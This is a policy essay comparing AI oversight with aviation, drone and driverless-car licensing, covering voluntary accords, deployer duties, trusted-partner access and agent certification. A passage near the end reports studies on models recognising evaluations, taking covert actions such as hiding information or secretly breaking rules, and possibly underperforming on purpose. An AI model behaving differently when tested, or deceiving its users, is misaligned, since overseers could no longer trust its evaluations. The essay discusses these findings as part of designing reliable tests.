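None of the three laws is a licensing law. A developer has to report to the authorities and can be fined for breaking the rules, but no one has to find it competent first. The advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of California's law, which mostly requires large developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. The EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks and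 provide adequate security.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which had proposed licensing three years earlier, did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of oversight in the two-page accord:

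1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

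The accord is voluntary, though it acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force planned a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate corrective action. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

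The September accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
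| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Four weeks is very little time for a frontier developer to hire a competent auditor. An earlier draft of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. The December deadlines also let a company hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

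On paper, the accord is much like a production certificate, which also requires a manufacturer to write down its controls, audit itself and put someone senior in charge. The board committee may even be better than aviation's accountable manager, who runs production and may not want to slow it down. An independent director has less reason to protect the release schedule.

The main difference is who decides that the system is good enough. A manufacturer writes its own quality manual, but the FAA must approve it. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards and chooses the auditor. The internal team is a little like the FAA's delegated units, whose members also work for the company they check, but it has no authority from any regulator. If the team finds a serious fault and management ignores it, nobody outside the company has to be told.

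A manufacturer that fails its audits can also lose its certificate and therefore its right to build, while a developer that ignores the accord loses only some goodwill at the White House. That goodwill may be useful, since the administration is ready to intervene against particular models, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in presenting voluntary ones as failures. Even so, a safety promise provides much less assurance if the developer can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

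State law could make parts of the accord binding. If a large developer writes its accord commitments into the safety framework it publishes in California, it must follow them as long as they remain there. California still wouldn't judge whether the commitments were strong enough.

Lawfare discusses a stronger arrangement that the executive branch is considering. Frontier developers would belong to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules with the force of law and enforces them under a government agency's supervision. A developer could appeal to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that the body's rules would stifle companies. Lawfare recommends designing the body's governance carefully to address these concerns.

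Aviation's experience with delegation suggests that the supervising agency should approve the people who make the most important safety findings, protect them from their employers, and keep the riskiest decisions for itself. If developers also had to pass an inspection to join, and could not train frontier models without joining, membership would amount to a licence.

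## Who plays the part of the airline?

A competent developer can still sell an approved model to a company that uses it carelessly. Aviation addresses this with the air carrier certificate, which covers how an airline uses aircraft that another company designed and built. In AI, the airline's counterpart could be the lab that trained the model, the cloud company that resells access to it, or the business that builds it into a product.

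### What the airline's certificate covers

Most of the detail is in the operations specifications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of operations specifications*, a scheduled airline's specifications must list each aircraft by type, registration and serial number, and every airport the airline regularly uses. The airline may not fly an aircraft or use an airport that isn't listed. The specifications also limit its routes, set the intervals between overhauls and inspections, and state whether it may carry hazardous materials. Specifications for charter companies and other on-demand operators are looser, giving a kind and area of operation without naming each airport.

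Most of these specifications are not part of the certificate, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operations specifications*. The FAA can therefore amend them when safety requires it, for example by removing one airport, without changing the rest of the airline's business.

The airline must also put qualified people in charge. It needs directors of safety, operations and maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector, and it must tell the FAA within 10 days if one of them leaves. A separate accountable executive, who controls the airline's money and staff, answers for its safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Before opening a new route, for instance, the airline must consider what could go wrong, decide whether the risk is acceptable and later check that its precautions are working. It must also give employees a confidential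 way to report hazards.

Operational control is the authority to start, conduct or end a flight. The airline is responsible for it, but the captain and the dispatcher share the decisions before takeoff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* requires the dispatcher to follow the flight's progress, and to cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely.

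Commercial pressure can interfere with that judgement. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule (FAA, *AC 120-101 CHG 1*).

An AI company playing the airline's part would therefore need to limit how people use a model, notice when something is going wrong, and be able to stop it.

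### The lab, the cloud company and the business

A lab that offers its own chatbot to the public does all three. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and separate programs check its answers for signs of hacking or biological misuse while it is still writing them. In higher-risk cases, the service may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and may then withhold the answer. OpenAI can also examine an account's other conversations, which helps it tell a persistent attacker from a security researcher. This monitoring is a little like a dispatcher following a flight, although OpenAI sees only the conversations, not what the user does next.

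A lab has less control when it sells access through a cloud company. According to Quartz (2026), one route to GPT-5.6 was Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents businesses models from several developers. Amazon knows who is paying and can close an account. But it has told Bedrock customers that it does not share their prompts with the models' developers, so a lab may know little about who uses its model there. In this role, Amazon is more like an aircraft leasing company, which can take back a 737 if an airline stops paying but doesn't plan the flights.

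The business that builds a model into a product chooses the task, the users and the tools. It can see what happens after the model answers, and it can switch off its own product. But it usually can't inspect the model or stop the lab from changing it.

| | Limits it sets | Misuse it can notice | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Broad rules for all customers | Suspicious requests and patterns within an account | One account or the whole service |
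| Cloud company | Terms of sale | Unusual traffic and anything its own filters flag | Access through its cloud |
| Business | Specific tasks, users and tools | Odd behaviour by its users, and harm that follows | Its own product |

### An assistant in a hospital

Suppose a small hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts instructions for patients going home. A software vendor built it on a lab's model and sells it to 300 hospitals. The lab prohibits all its customers from certain uses, the vendor decides which records the assistant can read, and the hospital decides which staff may use it and who must check the drafts.

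The assistant leaves a blood thinner off a patient's list of medicines, and a pharmacist notices. The lab's misuse filters wouldn't have caught the error, because an incomplete list of medicines looks much like a complete one. The hospital can stop using the assistant immediately. But it can't tell whether the other 299 hospitals have the same problem, and the vendor may need the lab's help to find the cause.

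The lab is better placed to catch deliberate misuse. If a hospital employee asks the assistant to write malware, the lab's filters may flag the request before anyone at the hospital knows. But the lab's customer is the vendor, so unless the vendor labels each hospital's traffic, the lab may have to either ignore the request or cut off all 300 hospitals.

Filters can also block questions that the hospital would allow. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might ask how the toxin works, and a filter without that context could block the answer. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It is working with business customers on safety controls they can operate themselves, and on access that depends on the risk of a particular customer or task. Those arrangements would be fairly close to operations specifications, though OpenAI rather than a regulator would write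 them.

The hospital is the closest match to the airline for medical mistakes, and the lab is the closest match for hacking and other dangerous misuse. Aviation has a useful way of dividing responsibility when two companies operate one flight. When an airline hires an aircraft and its crew from another airline, called a wet lease, the FAA examines the contract, determines which company has operational control and records the arrangement in the operations specifications.

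An AI regulator could similarly require the lab, vendor and hospital to agree in writing on who watches for each kind of problem and who must act. The hospital should control medical use, including whether to stop it, while the lab keeps the power to block dangerous misuse. The vendor should have to tell every hospital when one finds a fault.

The hospital would also need a way to work without the assistant, because someone else could shut it off. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that losing access had significantly affected its business.

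### When the lab is also the airline

The hospital's assistant involves several companies, but OpenAI is the designer, manufacturer and airline for ChatGPT. The Air Mail Act of 1934 broke up such combinations in aviation by barring any company with an airmail contract from holding an interest in another aviation company after the end of that year. Airlines depended on mail income, so few could afford to give up their contracts. United Aircraft & Transport split into United Air Lines, Boeing's aircraft company and an eastern manufacturer, United Aircraft, which included the engine maker Pratt & Whitney.

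Common ownership affected who could buy the best aircraft. When Boeing introduced its fast 247 airliner in 1933, its sister airline had already ordered the first 60. TWA, a rival, didn't want to wait, so it asked other manufacturers for a competing design. Douglas built one, which led to the DC-3, one of the most successful airliners in history. An AI lab is similarly tempted to give its own products a new model before competing businesses can use it.

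Separate ownership also helps safety. Southwest can refuse a Boeing aircraft it doesn't trust, and its engineers and pilots have reason to look for faults before accepting one. When a lab launches its model in its own chatbot, the lab's employees decide whether to accept the model.

But a lab learns a lot from running its own service. OpenAI has a process for reproducing newly discovered ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, blocking them and testing for similar weaknesses. Breaking up the labs could slow that work. A regulator could probably get much of the benefit of separation by requiring a lab to hold a separate operating certificate, with managers who can stop the service and don't report to the people selling it.

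### Too many deployers to certify

Fewer than 100 companies hold the certificates needed to fly large airliners on scheduled American services. About 2,000 more run charter and small commuter flights under lighter rules. OpenAI said in November 2025 that more than 1 million businesses worldwide were using its products as direct customers. That figure excludes businesses that use other labs' models or buy software with a model built in.

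If inspectors worked 250 days a year and spent one day at each of those million businesses, a round of visits would take 4,000 inspectors a full year. A day would be far too short to judge a hospital's procedures, and much longer than needed for a florist who uses ChatGPT to write advertisements. A universal certificate for deployers would therefore be either unworkable or too superficial to do much good.

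Regulators could reduce the number by licensing only high-risk uses. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would have done this by licensing the developer. The hospital might need a licence to let an assistant rank emergency patients, but not to let it tidy up meeting notes. The regulator could then focus on the uses where mistakes are most dangerous. But staff can change what a general assistant is used for by typing a different question, while an airline can't so easily turn a flight to Denver into a flight to Tokyo. The licence would have to restrict which tools and records the assistant can use, as well as describe its purpose.

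Microsoft's original plan relied mainly on existing law for applications. The hospital must already protect patients' privacy, patients can sue over negligent treatment, and medical regulators can oversee software that diagnoses disease. These authorities understand medicine, and they can hold the hospital responsible whether or not it used AI. But negligence law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt, and medical regulators have little expertise in malware. Existing law is therefore better suited to the missing blood thinner than to the employee who wants to hack another company.

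The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties instead of requiring them to hold licences. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and give them the authority to intervene. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess how certain systems would affect people's rights before first using them.

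This is much like an airline's safety management system, except that no authority has to approve the deployer beforehand. Emergency patient triage is high-risk under the Act, while a tool that only tidies notes would probably fall outside that category. If a deployer changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the deployer takes on the supplier's heavier duties. That rule could apply to a hospital that started using its note-taking assistant for triage.

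The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Some lighter duties still took effect in August 2026 as planned, including requirements for deployers to disclose deepfakes and tell people when an emotion-recognition system is being used on them.

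Of these approaches, the EU's suits the most deployers, because its duties apply without an inspector visiting each one first. Licences would be worth the extra cost for a few uses, such as triage, where a mistake can kill someone before a court or regulator can respond.

### The "trusted partners"

The United States has tried something closer to approving operators for its most capable models. Under Executive Order 14409, "trusted partners" get early access to a covered frontier model. The order, published in the Federal Register, also names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that the government should help obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the order has no test for deciding whom to trust, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier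 Model Framework* that it doesn't define "trusted partners".

The government was choosing recipients before it had finished designing the process. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking skill had alarmed them in the spring.

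On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. The government had approved each company's participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected a gradual release but not government approval of each customer.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed the names and the government gave feedback. The company's announcement was milder, referring to partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz. In practice, OpenAI seems to have drawn up the list and given the government a veto.

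Nobody published the criteria. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic was slightly more informative, since it at least described what the recipients do.

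The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

A short preview can help if the chosen companies find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Even a hospital that wasn't on the list would benefit from safer software. But its own security staff would have to wait for the model, and OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users.

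The government's role grew after the release. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the programme would also put the White House in charge of approving partner lists, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI had controlled for their existing cybersecurity programmes. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

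Nolan reports that the unpublished August framework also covers the list of trusted partners. Companies want to join but don't know how membership works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, in the newsletter Technopolitik, Bharath Reddy argues that the government's role in choosing partners makes cooperation "a competitive asset" for developers. Early access could be just as valuable to the partners, since a bank with a better security tool than its rivals has an advantage.

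Secret selection also makes favouritism easier. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. A company that suspected such treatment would have little recourse, because the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

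In October, Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, publish criteria based on what a partner does. A hospital could then qualify because it protects an essential service, regardless of its connections in Washington. This would fix the most obvious defect, but it would cover only admission. An airline must also keep qualified managers, look for new hazards and stay within its operations specifications for as long as it operates.

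## Who or what would hold the pilot's licence?

Even a certified airline must use pilots whom the FAA has examined individually. In AI, a regulator could examine the person who types a request, the professional who checks the result, or the engineer who trains or runs the model. It could also examine the AI agent itself, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a hospital's prescription system without step-by-step direction.

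### How a pilot earns a certificate and keeps it

eCFR's *Part 61* sets out the rules for pilots. Someone who wants to fly for pleasure usually applies for a private pilot certificate and must first pass a knowledge test on subjects such as weather, navigation and air law. The applicant must also log at least 40 hours of flight, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone, under the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aeronautical Experience (private Pilot)*. An examiner then gives a practical test, questioning the applicant on the ground and flying with them. The required skills, listed in *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024), include navigation, emergencies and stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

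An airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying and harder tests. The certificate carries ratings, which are permissions to fly particular kinds of aircraft. Every jet airliner requires its own type rating, so a captain qualified on the Airbus A320 needs a different rating to fly a Boeing 737.

The certificate doesn't expire, but a pilot can lose the right to use it. A pilot who wants to carry passengers must normally have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days, and must fly with an instructor for a review every two years. Airline captains usually have a check or simulator training every six months. They also need regular medical examinations, every six months from age 40.

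Pilot licensing works because a person's abilities usually change slowly. A pilot who handles a crosswind well on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, and anyone with 1,500 flight hours has flown in many kinds of weather.

### The ordinary user

A test for ordinary users could check whether they know that models invent facts and that they shouldn't paste a patient's records into a public chatbot. It might prevent some careless mistakes. But the United States had about 850,000 active pilots at the end of 2024, while OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people worldwide used ChatGPT every week. Examining even a small share of them would be a huge job, and most would be using it for low-risk tasks such as writing a cover letter.

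A test would also do little against malicious users. Somebody who wants help writing malware can learn the right answers, and may know the subject better than the examiner. Identity checks would make such people easier to trace, but a company can run those checks without a test.

The FAA has a lighter requirement for people who fly drones as a hobby. They must pass a free online safety test, which lets them correct each wrong answer until they get it right. The test educates people without excluding anyone, and a similar one is about the most a government could reasonably require of chatbot users.

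A stricter licence makes more sense for the few users who want a model with some of its safeguards removed. A security researcher, for example, may need a model that will write working attacks. A regulator could check the researcher's identity, employer and purpose, and grant something like a pilot's rating for that use alone. There would be few enough applicants to check, and approving the wrong one could do serious harm.

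### The professional who supervises the work

A supervisor's test would check whether the person can recognise a wrong answer in their own field, knows how the model tends to fail, and can stop the model. The licence could prevent harm caused by people approving bad work they don't understand.

Many of these people already hold a professional licence. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed, in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Their law licences had not prevented the mistake, but the court knew who had signed the brief and whom to punish. For doctors and lawyers, adding questions about AI to existing examinations would probably do more good than creating another certificate.

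The case for a new licence is stronger where an AI system runs something dangerous and nobody has to be qualified to oversee it. Nuclear power is a useful precedent. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) notes that nuclear operators need a minimum education and minimum hours of supervised operation. A similar requirement would suit the person overseeing AI on a power grid, whom Microsoft's 2023 plan would have left unlicensed.

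But an examination can't guarantee that a supervisor will pay attention. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, who was there to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is tedious, and people do it badly. A regulator would also need to limit how long supervisors work and how many agents each one watches.

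### The engineer

A licensing test for engineers could cover security, model evaluation and how to halt a training run. A licence might prevent an engineer from skipping a safety test or starting a run with the monitoring switched off. The closest aviation counterpart is the mechanic, who signs for a repair and can lose a certificate over it. An engineer who had to sign for a model's tests would have a personal reason to resist a manager in a hurry.

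Examining engineers would be difficult, though, because methods change quickly and the field has no settled body of knowledge. Hundreds of people may also work on one model, most of whom control very little of it.

The American council that writes engineering licensing examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers in the United States can work without a licence, so few had any reason to take it. An AI licence would need legal force to avoid the same result, and it would work best for the holders of a few named posts, such as the person who authorises a training run or a release.

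### Is an agent software or an operator?

None of these people controls the AI in quite the way a pilot controls an aircraft. If the hospital's assistant stopped drafting instructions and started renewing prescriptions on its own, it would be making decisions that a doctor used to make, so it seems natural to ask whether the assistant should pass the doctor's examination.

Lohn considers whether AI in aircraft, power plants and other systems where failure is dangerous should be certified like an operator or like software. Regulators certify operators through tests, hours of experience and continued monitoring of their fitness for duty. They certify software by examining how its designers built and tested it. The designers of conventional automatic brakes decide in advance how a car will respond to its radar, and reviewers can check those decisions in the code. An AI system works out its response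 during use, after testing has ended, so it resembles an operator.

Lohn still concludes that software procedures suit AI better for now. He writes that licensing AI as an operator is a promising subject for research, but that the existing rules for operators were made for humans and are hard to apply to anything else. His main argument is that copies of an AI model lack the variety of human pilots. Because pilots differ, they are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day, but testing each one in depth is too slow and expensive. In-depth testing is more practical for AI because the results apply to every copy of a model, though the copies also share flaws and are therefore more likely to fail together.

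Unlike human drivers, some of whom also handle dead traffic lights badly, the cars in a driverless fleet can all fail in the same way at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

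Whether an agent is treated as software or as an operator also affects how reliable it has to be. Aviation's strictest software level corresponds to roughly one failure in a billion hours, and the lowest level with a numerical target corresponds to one in a thousand. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997 percent of the time to reach even that lower level. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in 100 attempts, although they outperformed people on the same task. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the software and operator standards remains, so an agent could easily outperform the average doctor and still fail the software standard.

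Aviation can tolerate human error because it has spent a century building safeguards against it, such as checklists, alarms and a second pilot. Judging an agent by the human standard is fair only if those safeguards also work against the agent's errors. A second copy of the same model does not provide the independent check that a second pilot does, and an agent without one should have to meet a stricter standard than the person it replaces.

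Regulators have already approved one pilotless passenger aircraft by certifying its flying software as part of the design. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) notes that EHang's EH216-S, an electric air taxi made in China, received a type certificate. Because the certificate covered the software, the software did not need a pilot's licence.

In medicine, some lawmakers want to combine the two routes. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill from Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need authorisation from the state, as a doctor does, and approval from the Food and Drug Administration, as a medical device does. Utah went further in January 2026 by announcing a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first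 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone in that class. This is similar to a student pilot's supervised hours, with a separate rating for each class of medicine.

### What would an agent's flying hours prove?

If doctors found no serious errors in 250 prescription renewals, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1 in 84. A rate of 1 in 84 would be poor for a pharmacy. We accept similarly thin evidence about people because we already know a lot about them. A young doctor who has passed medical school and prescribed sensibly 250 times is unlikely to do something bizarre on the 251st. A model can pass the same examinations and still fail in ways that no doctor would.

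Flight hours both build a human pilot's skill and provide evidence of it. A model's logged hours provide only evidence, because running a model doesn't change its weights. An agent may keep notes from earlier tasks, but the underlying model is no more experienced after 1,500 hours than after one.

An AI agent's hours of operation are easy to accumulate. A developer could run 1,500 copies for an hour and report 1,500 hours, which would mean little if every copy had done the same easy task. A regulator would do better to specify the situations an agent must handle, including rare ones, instead of a minimum number of hours.

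Requiring the hours to come from one copy working in real time would cause a different problem, because a new model could replace it before it had logged enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. An agent that worked day and night between those dates would have logged 696 hours, less than half an airline pilot's minimum, and its successor would have started with none.

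A more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which makes it harder to design a practical test for agents.

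A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real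 use.

Pilots always know when an examiner is in the cockpit, but practical tests are still useful, partly because they mostly measure skill. A pilot can't land well in a crosswind merely by noticing the examiner. Carefulness is easier to fake, since a pilot can read every checklist aloud on the day of the test and skip half of them the next week. The same is true of AI agents. Recognising a test won't give a model medical knowledge it lacks, so a test can still show that it has enough. A test is much weaker evidence that the model will stay within its permissions when nobody seems to be checking. It can also miss a dangerous skill if the model deliberately performs badly.

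Agents have an advantage over pilots because an inspector can examine records of their ordinary work afterwards, so nothing in the task reveals that anyone will check. The hospital's regulator could review a random sample of real renewals every month. This would be better evidence of everyday conduct than any examination, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles a rare emergency. The regulator would still need simulations to test that, and the model might recognise them.

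The regulator would also have to decide what the licence covers. The same weights can run one agent that reads prescriptions and another that sends them to the pharmacy. Aviation's ratings are a good solution. Each approval could name a task, a set of tools and a limit on what the agent may do alone.

The agent shouldn't hold the licence, however. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful because losing a certificate means losing their livelihood. Suspending an agent's licence would cost its owner money, and only the owner could pay a fine or compensate a patient. The agent should have to pass the tests, but the company that runs it should hold the approval and answer for the agent. Regulators of drones and driverless cars have adopted much the same arrangement.

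### Drones without licensed pilots

Under the FAA's current rules, Part 107, most commercial drones can't fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and would fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground.

To fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), a company would need an FAA permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for higher-risk work. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two main posts for certified operators. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither post would require an airman certificate.

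According to DroneXL (2025), the FAA wants to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations" because software would do most of the flying. The agency calls this a corporate responsibility model. A flight coordinator could give only simple commands, such as a change of height or heading, and couldn't steer with a joystick. The coordinator would need just five hours' experience in the past year on the model of drone being flown, and no medical certificate. If the manufacturer's instructions didn't call for a coordinator, and the FAA agreed, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

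The proposal would still include some checks on individuals. Staff would have to pass a government security check, and the rules would limit them to a 14-hour day and a 50-hour week. The company would have to make sure they were trained and competent, a job the FAA does itself for pilots.

This seems reasonable for a small drone inspecting a pipeline, since it has no passengers and flies mostly below other traffic. It is harder when the drone meets an aircraft with people on board. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on that part in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

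The rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing them since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue them by 7 December.

### Driverless cars in California

California issues driverless-car permits to companies, in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply for a deployment permit. In June 2026, the State Assembly counted 36 companies with permission to test with a driver and six with permission to test without one. To charge passengers, a company needs separate approval from the state's utilities commission. The commission summarised its requirements when it approved a Waymo filing in August (CPUC, 2026).

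Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These miles are the software's equivalent of a pilot's flying hours and, like flying hours, they prove little on their own. At 95 percent confidence, a car that covers 50,000 miles without a crash could still have an average rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles. American drivers average roughly half a million miles per police-recorded crash. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe.

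People still need licences in this system, even when nobody is in the driver's seat. A remote assistant, who sends advice to a car that can't handle a situation, must have a valid driving licence. A remote driver, who controls the car directly, must have had one for three years, with no points for negligent driving. The DMV told the Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so the person helping a car in San Francisco may be on another continent.

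| Check on an airline pilot | Proposed Part 108 | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and practical tests | Company ensures that staff are competent | Company submits a safety case and trains remote staff |
| 1,500 flight hours | Flight coordinator has 5 hours on that model of drone | Ordinary cars cover 50,000 test miles in each phase |
| Type rating | Permit covers one of eight kinds of operation | Permit limits where cars may drive |
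| Medical examination | No medical certificate, but limits on working hours | Limits on working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks |

The April rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's service. Before then, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars run by Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. After claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, the DMV took away the company's permission to operate without a driver, and Cruise never got it back.

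The DMV used its narrower power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways across the state. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into construction zones were an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

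The order works like the removal of a rating. Waymo's cars can still drive on city streets within their permitted area, which the DMV had enlarged a year earlier, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. They can return to freeways once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. A promise may not be enough, since the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

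If three human taxi drivers had entered a closed lane, the state would have had no reason to ban every other taxi driver from the freeway. It had a reason to ban all of Waymo's cars because they share their software. Waymo evidently accepted this reasoning, since it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order doesn't apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

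California has been less successful at adapting traffic tickets. Since January 2026, police officers have been able to give a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, but the notice has no set penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. A human driver pays a fine and loses the licence after collecting too many points. Applying the same points system to a fleet would be unfair, because Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, about as far as 1,700 average American drivers would in that time. Even an excellent fleet would collect enough points for a suspension fairly quickly, so the state would have to count violations per million miles.

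## What would a licence for a data center correspond to?

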